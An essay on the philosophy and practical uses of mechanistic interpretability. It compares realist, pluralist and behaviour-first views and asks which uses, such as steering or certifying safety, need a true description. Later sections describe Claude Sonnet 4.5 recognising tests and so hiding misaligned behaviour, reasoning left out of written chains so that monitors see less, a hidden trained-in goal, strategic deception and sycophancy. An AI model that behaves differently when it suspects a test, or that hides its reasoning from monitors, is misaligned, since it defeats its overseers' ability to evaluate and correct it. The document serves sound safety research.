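A network could have definite parts that nobody can understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term *alien concepts* for concepts that a network uses but that can't be translated into human terms. Their *principle of explanatory optimism* is a conjecture that such concepts aren't a serious obstacle. In its strong version, people could understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence of the relevant kind, given enough time and good explanations, and in its weak version, most of it.

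They give no argument that either version is true, and say that researchers should consider changing direction if someone refutes the weak one. They do draw an analogy with computers. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, so perhaps any mind that can explain things in general can understand any other mind of the same kind. But simulating something isn't the same as understanding it, since a person could work through a network's calculations with a pencil and still not know why it gave its answer.

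The evidence from small networks is mildly encouraging. Networks that multiply modulo a prime, for example, seemed to use alien concepts until researchers listed the numbers in a better order. We can infer little from this about large models, whose tasks may have no tidy mathematical description.

### Virtues for choosing between rivals

Realists also need a way to choose between two explanations that both look good. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) start from the dispute over whether networks that learn groups use matrix representations or cosets. They propose comparing rival explanations by their *explanatory virtues*, properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. These include accuracy, success on new data, simplicity and the use of general laws.

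One of the less familiar virtues is *co-explanation*, which rewards an explanation for linking observations instead of accounting for them one at a time:

$$\text{CoEx}(E) = \log \frac{P(x_1, \ldots, x_n \mid E)}{P(x_1 \mid E) \times \cdots \times P(x_n \mid E)}$$

Suppose two attention heads are each active on half of all inputs, and always on the same half. An explanation that treats them as unrelated gives a 0.25 probability that both are active on a given input. An explanation in which both read the same signal gives 0.5. The second explanation scores log₂(0.5/0.25) = 1 bit, and the first scores zero.

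Another virtue is being *hard to vary*. Ayonrinde and Jaburi score an explanation by subtracting its complexity from the logarithm of its accuracy, and call it hard to vary if no small change to it would raise the score. A special case that takes 10 bits to state is worth adding only if it improves the fit by more than 10 bits. The score therefore penalises exceptions added to rescue a failing explanation.

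Simplicity is the most troublesome virtue because there are several ways to measure it. For the autoencoder with three colours and three shapes, counting active entries favours the dictionary of nine combinations, which uses one entry per input instead of two. If we count bits instead, and every combination is equally common, picking one of the nine combinations takes the same number of bits (about 3.17) as picking a colour and a shape separately (about 1.58 each). But the dictionary of separate colours and shapes has only six entries, so the total description is shorter. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that switching from counting entries to description length avoided unwanted splitting in real autoencoders and gave a principled way to choose the dictionary size.

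They also recommend *compact proofs*, in which researchers use an explanation to prove that the network's accuracy is at least a certain value. Running all 12,769 inputs through the addition network would establish its exact accuracy, but this is slow. An explanation that shortens the proof without weakening the guarantee much must have captured some of the network's structure. Nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees this way for much larger models.

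Some of these virtues are better evidence of truth than others. Wrong explanations tend to fail on new data, so success on new data is evidence for an explanation. Simplicity is a guide to what a network does only if training favours simple solutions, which is plausible for the addition network with weight decay but needs separate evidence for other networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves say that how to define simplicity for interpretability is an open question.

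### No single true decomposition

Iwan Williams and colleagues argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers should stop looking for the "One True Decomposition" of a network. They draw on biology, where mechanisms contain other mechanisms. A neuroscientist can treat a neuron's firing as a simple step in one mechanism, then ask how firing works and find another mechanism, in which ion channels open and close. Neither level is more real than the other, and which one matters depends on the question. They conclude that researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. If they are right, the splitting of features into narrower ones in larger autoencoders isn't necessarily a defect.

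Choosing a description to suit the question works well when the descriptions fit inside one another, as broad and narrow dictionary entries do. But some rival descriptions contradict each other at the same level, and there a description can be wrong even if no level is privileged. The Clock and the Pizza, for example, give different scores for the same sum, so they can't both be right about one network, whatever the purpose.

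A pluralist can reply that divisions can also cut across each other without conflict. A surgeon divides the body into regions such as the arm and the chest, while a cardiologist follows the blood vessels through all of them. Both divisions are real because they are compatible. This seems right, so two different lists of parts aren't necessarily rivals. To find out whether they are, researchers have to try to derive conflicting predictions from them.

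### What behaviour adds

Williams and colleagues also object to treating the study of behaviour as inferior to the study of a system's internals. Behaviour shows what needs explaining, and unusual errors can reveal which algorithm a system uses. For example, the sums on which a Pizza network performs poorly reveal its algorithm.

Friedman and Duede (2026) go further in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, arguing that behaviour should come first. One of their examples is the weakly electric fish, which uses an electric field to locate things in the dark. Researchers had mapped how the fish respond to signals applied to the whole body. They learned only by watching the fish hunt that such signals are mainly communication from other fish, whereas prey produce narrow, local ones. When they applied narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would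 otherwise have missed.

Friedman and Duede mainly criticize what Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, calls propositional interpretability, which explains AI systems in terms of attitudes such as belief and desire. Researchers often look for beliefs by training a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts from a model's activations whether a statement is true. Friedman and Duede object that a probe can't distinguish believing something from merely accepting it for practical purposes, as a lawyer might accept a client's innocence during a trial. What someone accepts can change with the practical stakes, while beliefs should respond to evidence. To tell them apart, we need to vary the stakes and the evidence and see how the system responds.

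A probe's results also depend on the concepts the researcher chooses. Probes of a model that predicts moves in the board game Othello gave very different results when researchers labelled the pieces by colour than when they labelled them "mine" and "yours".

These are good reasons to be careful with words like "belief", which describe a role that a state plays across many situations. They matter less for claims about a narrower job, such as "this head copies names". Behaviour can't settle everything either, since different mechanisms can produce the same outputs. Researchers also found some of the failures that Friedman and Duede describe through probing itself, as when probes for truth trained on affirmative statements failed on negated ones. Friedman and Duede accept that work on internal mechanisms can produce important results, but think it provides neither a full explanation nor the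 largest part of one.

### Do the parts stand for anything in the world?

An earlier paper, *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (Duede, 2023), distinguishes *model-directed* interpretation, which is about how a network reaches its output, from *world-directed* interpretation, which is about the thing the network makes predictions about. In a regression that predicts people's weight from their height, the coefficient describes a fact about people, how many kilograms go with each extra centimetre. By contrast, physicists have modelled fluids as particles that hop between points on a grid, which gives the right overall flow even though real fluids have no grid.

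Duede argues that neural networks are more like the grid model. Their inputs and outputs stand for things in the world, but the evidence doesn't justify a general belief that individual units, layers and weights do. One of Duede's examples is a network that predicts the energy involved in forming a material. Its developers observed that the first layer grouped elements much as the periodic table does, and that later layers dealt with interactions between elements. They took this as evidence that the network had learned chemistry. Duede replies that each layer transforms the numbers from the previous one, and that combining functions isn't the same as combining concepts.

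Duede also argues that when representation is distributed, content is too arbitrary to attribute to individual units. If every unit helps to represent everything, then changing one weight or retraining the network changes what every unit contributes.

But variation between training runs doesn't show that a particular network lacks definite content. The five addition networks used different frequencies, and ablation confirmed that each network depended on its own frequencies. Duede's argument also considers only two cases, one where individual units have their own meanings and one where contents are spread across the whole network. The network that stores *x* and *y* along two diagonals fits neither case, because both neurons help represent both quantities, but each quantity has its own direction.

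Claude's character count is a harder case for Duede. The length of a line is a property of the text that no input token contains, and changing the corresponding subspace changed where Claude broke the line. Duede's best reply is that the claim is general, so a few well-tested cases don't refute it, and that a character count is still close to the input. A direction that predicts a material's energy might reflect a quirk of the data instead of a fact about chemistry. Hu and colleagues agree, and treat a mechanism inside a model as a source of hypotheses about the world that need independent tests. Duede's scepticism therefore weakens the first use of the no-miracles argument, but hardly affects claims about which parts a network uses.

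### Real patterns

In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett takes a position between realism and fiction. An object's centre of gravity isn't one of its particles, and it may lie in empty space, as a ring's does. Dennett compares it with "Dennett's lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere containing every sock he has lost. Both are abstract points, but only the centre of gravity is useful in science, which is why Dennett thinks it deserves to be taken seriously.

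According to the Santa Fe Institute, Dennett judges how real a pattern is likely to be by its *compressibility*. Suppose a string of 1,000 digits alternates between 0 and 1, with ten errors. Copying it out takes 1,000 bits. Each error's position needs about 10 bits, so stating the rule and the positions takes little more than 100, and by this test the pattern is real despite the errors.

For networks, the result of this test depends on what we want to compress. "It adds modulo 113" replaces a table of 12,769 answers with a few words, but it describes Clock and Pizza networks equally well and doesn't identify the parts of either. A list of parts also has to compress the network's internal activity and its responses to interventions.

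We also have to count the length of any translation between the description and the network. This gives Dennett a good answer to the flexible translations that matched an algorithm even to untrained language models. The algorithm was short, but a full description would have to include the translation, which did much of the computation. More than one description can still compress the same activations. The ten features and the curve both compress Claude's activations, so both are real patterns, though the curve is the shorter description.

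### Knowledge by touch

Mazviita Chirimuuta's book *The Brain Abstracted* challenges the idea that science should describe things as they are apart from us. In *Making Things Simple, Making Simple Things*, a summary of the book's conclusions, Chirimuuta argues that no model in neuroscience can capture the full complexity of a neural system. Even the most successful models would fail if good models had to show nature exactly as it is, so Chirimuuta concludes that this standard is wrong.

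Her alternative, *haptic realism*, compares science to active touch. People learn the shape of an object by handling it, and what they learn depends on both the object and the handling. Scientists simplify to isolate the causes that matter for medicine and technology. They sometimes change what they study, for example by breeding laboratory animals in which certain causes are easier to see.

Interpretability researchers do this too. For example, the line widths they chose when rewrapping text to study line breaking may have affected the shape of the helix they found in Llama.

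The comparison with brains is limited because researchers can read every weight in a network and repeat any run exactly. They can therefore check a simplified description against the full record and find out which of its properties come from the simplification. Chirimuuta could reply that nobody understands the full record, and that people can understand only versions simplified for a purpose. That is true, but a purpose can determine which question people ask without determining the answer.

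### When two decompositions pass the same tests

The positions differ most clearly in what they lead us to expect from rival descriptions.

| Position | What to expect when two decompositions pass the same tests |
| --- | --- |
| Realism (Ayonrinde and Jaburi) | Better tests will favour one, or show that both approximate the same structure |
| Pluralism (Williams and colleagues) | Both may survive, because they describe different levels or serve different aims |
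| Behaviour first (Friedman and Duede) | The tests covered too few situations, and differences may appear in new ones |
| Scepticism (Duede) | Passing doesn't show that the parts in either one stand for things in the world |
| Real patterns (Dennett) | Both are real if they compress and predict, though one may do it better |
| Haptic realism (Chirimuuta) | Each partly reflects how its makers handled the network, so neither has to be the final one |

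No position does best in every case. Realists would have been right to keep testing the constant-attention network, because the Pizza formula fitted its scores much better than the Clock formula did. Pluralists better account for dictionaries that describe a topic broadly or narrowly. Where autoencoders agree on a region of activation space but not on its axes, realists can so far claim only that the region is real.

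Hu and colleagues offer a way to proceed without settling the general dispute. They treat the choice of unit, whether neuron, feature, circuit or subspace, as a hypothesis, and set limits on what each kind of evidence supports:

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A probe can read a property from the activations | The information is present | Whether the network uses it |
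| Changing a component changes the behaviour | The component matters | What it does |
| Several components have known roles | A list of roles | How the components depend on one another |
| The account holds across seeds, tasks or model sizes | Something stable at that level | Whether another level would be more stable |

All of this also depends on how researchers measure, and if a result is unstable at one level, they may go back and choose a different unit.

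They illustrate the third row with an experiment on mice. While a mouse waits to make a movement, activity in a region on both sides of its brain predicts what it will do. Recordings alone can't show whether one side holds the plan independently, both hold copies, or each needs the other. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity was disturbed but quickly recovered. When they silenced both, activity didn't recover before the wait ended. Each side can therefore maintain the plan and help restore it in the other. A description that gave the plan to one side alone would have fit the recordings but still been wrong, whatever anyone wanted to use it for.

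## Which uses need a true description

A false description can still suggest useful experiments. Someone who wrongly believed that the mouse's plan was held in one side of its brain might have silenced that side and discovered the mistake. Other uses need a more accurate description, and certifying that a model has no dangerous disposition needs the most accurate one.

| Use | What the description has to get right |
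| --- | --- |
| Suggesting hypotheses | Nothing in particular, if someone checks each suggestion by other means |
| Predicting behaviour on familiar inputs | The outputs, on that kind of input |
| Steering or editing | The effects of the intervention, including side effects |
| Predicting behaviour on unfamiliar inputs | Something that still goes along with the behaviour when the inputs change |
| Certifying that a dangerous disposition is absent | Everything that could produce the disposition, on any input the model might receive |

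### Suggestions that someone will check

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of language models in which one turns an activation vector into a short text and the other turns the text back into a vector. Both start as copies of the model under study. Training rewards them for a reconstruction close to the original vector, and nothing in the reward requires the text to be true. The finished pairs recovered 60% to 80% of the variance.

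The researchers used this method to find out why an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The texts described a user whose first language was "really" Russian. That led the researchers to faulty training examples whose prompts had been translated into English but whose replies had been left in the original language. Those examples would have been in the training data even if the texts had been a lucky guess.

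The texts are often wrong about details. For a passage about a royal dynasty, for example, they may name a king the passage never mentions. They usually get the theme right, and claims that recur at neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. A false hypothesis wastes some of a researcher's time, but it does more harm if it is so convincing that nobody checks it or looks for another cause.

Some useful hypotheses are about the data rather than the network. At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues were building classifiers to detect harmful requests when they noticed that a sparse autoencoder's entry for question marks separated their harmful examples from their harmless ones. Only the harmless examples included questions, so they cleaned the data. They point out that the autoencoder could have been trained on a different model, because they used its entries only to describe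 the text. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that simpler methods found such problems about as well.

### Familiar inputs

A description that only has to predict familiar cases can rely on anything that correlates with the right answer in those cases. In the uncleaned data, every question was harmless, so the rule "questions are harmless" was always correct. If people then started phrasing harmful requests as questions, the rule would classify them all as harmless, and nobody could have predicted this failure from its earlier accuracy.

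Labels for neurons can fail in the same way. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, AI Frontiers, 2025) describes a study of the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in BERT. The researchers found a compelling pattern in one dataset, but in another the neuron responded most to different kinds of sentences. The original label would have been fine for someone who only used the first dataset.

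### Steering

Steering requires a true claim about cause and effect, but the claim can be narrow. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) gives an example from Anthropic. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, the rate unexpectedly fell to 0% because the model had become much better at recognising tests. A team led by Jack Lindsey compared the model's activations on a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction for this recognition, then subtracted it. The rate rose to about 8%. The team understood little of the model's internals, and directions from sparse autoencoders worked no better than this simple one.

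This limited understanding is enough for someone who wants examples of misaligned behaviour to study. But as an estimate of how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, the 8% is accurate only if the subtraction removes the suspicion and changes nothing else that matters. If the subtraction also makes the model more careless, the experimenters have caused some of the misbehaviour. Google DeepMind calls ruling out such side effects a core difficulty.

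Fraser-Taliente and colleagues steered Claude by editing the texts their method produced. When Claude had to rhyme with "grab it", the text indicated that Claude was planning to end the next line with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit to a mouse in the text, converted both versions to vectors, and added the difference to Claude's activations. This worked about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd. One ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

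These failures are easy to see. Editing facts is riskier for anyone who needs the old knowledge to be gone, since the model can still contain it even when it gives the new answer.

### Detecting harmful requests

Smith and colleagues wanted a classifier that would still work when requests changed, and they expected sparse autoencoders to help. If the autoencoders' dictionary entries were close to the model's own concepts, a classifier that used only a few entries should pick up the concepts that matter and ignore accidental patterns. A *linear probe* can use any direction in activation space, so it has more opportunity to learn such patterns.

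They tested this on a layer of Gemma 2 9B, using 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples of the same kind, and 3,850 examples from different sources. Some harmful requests were disguised, and the disguises in the last set differed from those in training. Some harmless requests looked alarming, such as a request to count the words in a harmful text. They scored each classifier by the chance that it ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1.

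The linear probe scored 1.0 in training, 1.0 in validation and 0.999 on the unfamiliar requests. A classifier that used a single dictionary entry couldn't fit the training data. One that used about 20 entries fit the training data and was nearly perfect on familiar requests, but it did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap to the linear probe.

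The researchers also trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations, to see how much relevant information it had lost.

| Drop in performance when the probe uses the reconstruction | Training | Same kind of request | Unfamiliar requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original autoencoder | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Autoencoder trained further on chats | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

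The reconstruction was almost as good as the original on familiar requests, but the original autoencoder reduced the probe's performance by about 27 times as much on unfamiliar ones. Anyone who checked only the familiar requests would have concluded that the autoencoder had kept nearly everything relevant.

It isn't clear why the dictionary entries did worse. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of the model's concepts, or the autoencoder may have missed some of the concepts that matter. Smith and colleagues also suggest that the dictionary may represent accidental patterns just as well as relevant ones. In that case, even a perfect list of the model's features wouldn't be enough. A model can have a real feature for an accidental pattern, such as question marks, and a true description of the network doesn't by itself identify which features will remain reliable when the inputs change.

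The linear probe's success also shows that a classifier can handle new inputs without describing a mechanism. The probe is a single direction, and using it requires no claim about how the model computes that direction or whether the model uses it. But the researchers found that the probe generalises by testing it on new requests, and they would have to test it again if requests changed in another way. The probe also benefited from the cleaned data.

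A mechanistic description can be more useful here because it can predict where behaviour will change. The account of GPT-2's name circuit, for instance, led researchers to expect errors when a sentence repeated both names. An as-if description may happen to predict such a case correctly, but its success on old inputs is a poor reason to rely on it. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe researchers who spent months identifying the components behind one task in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Those components did less well when the format of the task changed slightly.

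### Judging interpretability by tasks

Google DeepMind's team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, judging them mainly by how accurately they reconstructed activations with a given number of active entries. Zero error would have been excellent, but the team could not tell from a smaller error what the autoencoders could do. After the comparison with linear probes and similar results elsewhere, the team gave this research lower priority but kept autoencoders as a tool for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

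*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* generalises from this experience. It recommends that researchers choose a goal that would help advanced AI go well, then find a *proxy task*, a measurable problem on today's models that tracks progress towards that goal. They should try simple methods such as prompting and probing first, and develop complicated ones only if those fail. In support, Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, cites the steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5, where a simple method worked better than complex ones. The team doesn't want everyone to stop trying to reverse-engineer networks, but it thinks researchers should judge that work by its results on tasks too.

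*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) objects that this will crowd out understanding. It argues that methods that look inside a model require more resources than methods that don't, so if researchers judge both by the same score, they will keep the methods that score well, whether or not those methods explain anything. A commenter on Google DeepMind's post adds that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world.

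The objection is right about some proxy tasks but not all. A classifier based on a useful fiction can still score well at detecting harmful requests. But the team also counts falsifiable predictions as proxy tasks, such as predicting which small change to a prompt will stop a model from behaving deceptively. In another of its examples, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and asked colleagues who hadn't been told the goal to find it. Success on tasks like these is evidence that a description is true, especially if rival descriptions predict something else. The team warns against trusting a proxy too much. For instance, a lie detector that only catches explicit admissions could get a perfect score and still miss strategic deception.

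Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of neural networks, by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. This has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Translating internal activity into text is proving tractable, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, though Lindsey says they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary defence.

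Part of the motivation is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic also needs to explain incidents in which its models misbehaved, and the explanation often depends on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

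This requires more of the translated texts. A researcher who uses one as a hypothesis can check it against the training data, but a monitor may have to act on it immediately. The model's written reasoning could serve as a check, but it is less useful when the model leaves more out. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their method to detect whether Claude suspected it was being tested, they had no record of its actual suspicions for comparison. Instead, they confirmed that the method reported suspicion more often in tests than in real use, and less often when they made the tests more realistic. This is good evidence that the reports track something relevant on average, but it doesn't show that any particular report is true.

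Cammarata is more optimistic about understanding the networks themselves. In the image model InceptionV1, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. With later improvements to the architecture, at least 99% were, using the same model size and training data. Labels for nearly all neurons would make it easier to find a dangerous mechanism. To rule one out, researchers would also need to know how the neurons work together and whether the labels are accurate on rare inputs.

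### Ruling out a dangerous disposition

Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that mechanistic interpretability is badly suited to this job. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind might be a paragraph long. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, a much simpler model should have been able to do the same work. Much of the complexity handles cases that no simple rule gets right, so a short explanation will leave out those cases, which are often the risky ones.

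The argument works better against an explanation of a whole model than against an explanation of one behaviour. Five frequencies account for nearly everything the addition network does, and an explanation of how Claude counts characters doesn't have to cover its knowledge of chemistry. But a claim that a model will *never* deceive anyone covers all its behaviour, including cases nobody has thought of. The argument is therefore strongest against this kind of claim, which is also the use that most needs a true description.

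*How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a 2023 discussion among researchers, considers how complete an explanation would have to be. The participants imagined replacing parts of a model with an explanation of them and measuring how much of its performance at predicting text remained. One participant estimated that losing 2% of GPT-4's advantage over a very simple baseline would reduce it to the level of GPT-3.5. An explanation that preserved 90% of that advantage might therefore cover only abilities that weaker models already had, and leave out whatever made the stronger model dangerous. Another participant replied that the difference between two such models is probably concentrated in a few crucial places, which researchers could study directly, but thought that listing all of a model's features to rule out deception might require explaining 99.9% of its performance.

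Even that may not be enough. If researchers can explain a model's behaviour on 99.9% of inputs, 100 out of every 100,000 inputs remain unexplained. If the model behaves dangerously on one input in 100,000, that input could easily be among them. An as-if description may also appear to cover the dangerous input but be wrong about it.

Finding a danger is much easier than ruling one out. If researchers use a partial description to find and confirm a single case of deception, the description was useful, even if much of the rest is wrong. If they find nothing, the model may be safe, or the description may lack the relevant part.

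Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, accepts much of the criticism but draws a different conclusion. To assess a model's risks, Potts would rely mainly on large teams of people and AI systems trying to expose its weaknesses. Interpretability would support this testing and become more important as the tests started to fail. In August 2025, Potts knew of no case in which interpretability had clearly made AI safer. When a version of GPT-4o became extremely eager to please its users, people noticed from its behaviour, and as far as the public knows, nobody used a circuit to diagnose or fix the problem. The later audits of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 come closer to a clear case of interpretability making AI safer.

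In a 2025 interview, Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's team, also defended partial understanding, but he saw no realistic prospect of understanding models well enough to certify them with the "robust guarantees" that some people want. The interviewer, Wiblin, summarised the alternative as picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time and using other techniques to fill the gaps.

How well techniques work together depends on whether they miss the same cases. If behavioural tests and an internal monitor each miss 10% of dangerous cases, together they miss 1% if their mistakes are unrelated, but still 10% if they miss exactly the same cases. The combined miss rate may be closer to 10% if researchers develop the monitor using only cases that behavioural tests have already found.

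Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather start from patterns of activity across many neurons and use them to make models more honest or harder to misuse, without first working out the mechanisms. They note that models often keep their overall behaviour after researchers remove entire layers, which suggests that individual components matter less than their organisation. Their approach may well be a better way to control common behaviour. But a pattern that tracks honesty in ordinary conversations can fail in a rare one, so their objection about rare cases applies to this approach too.
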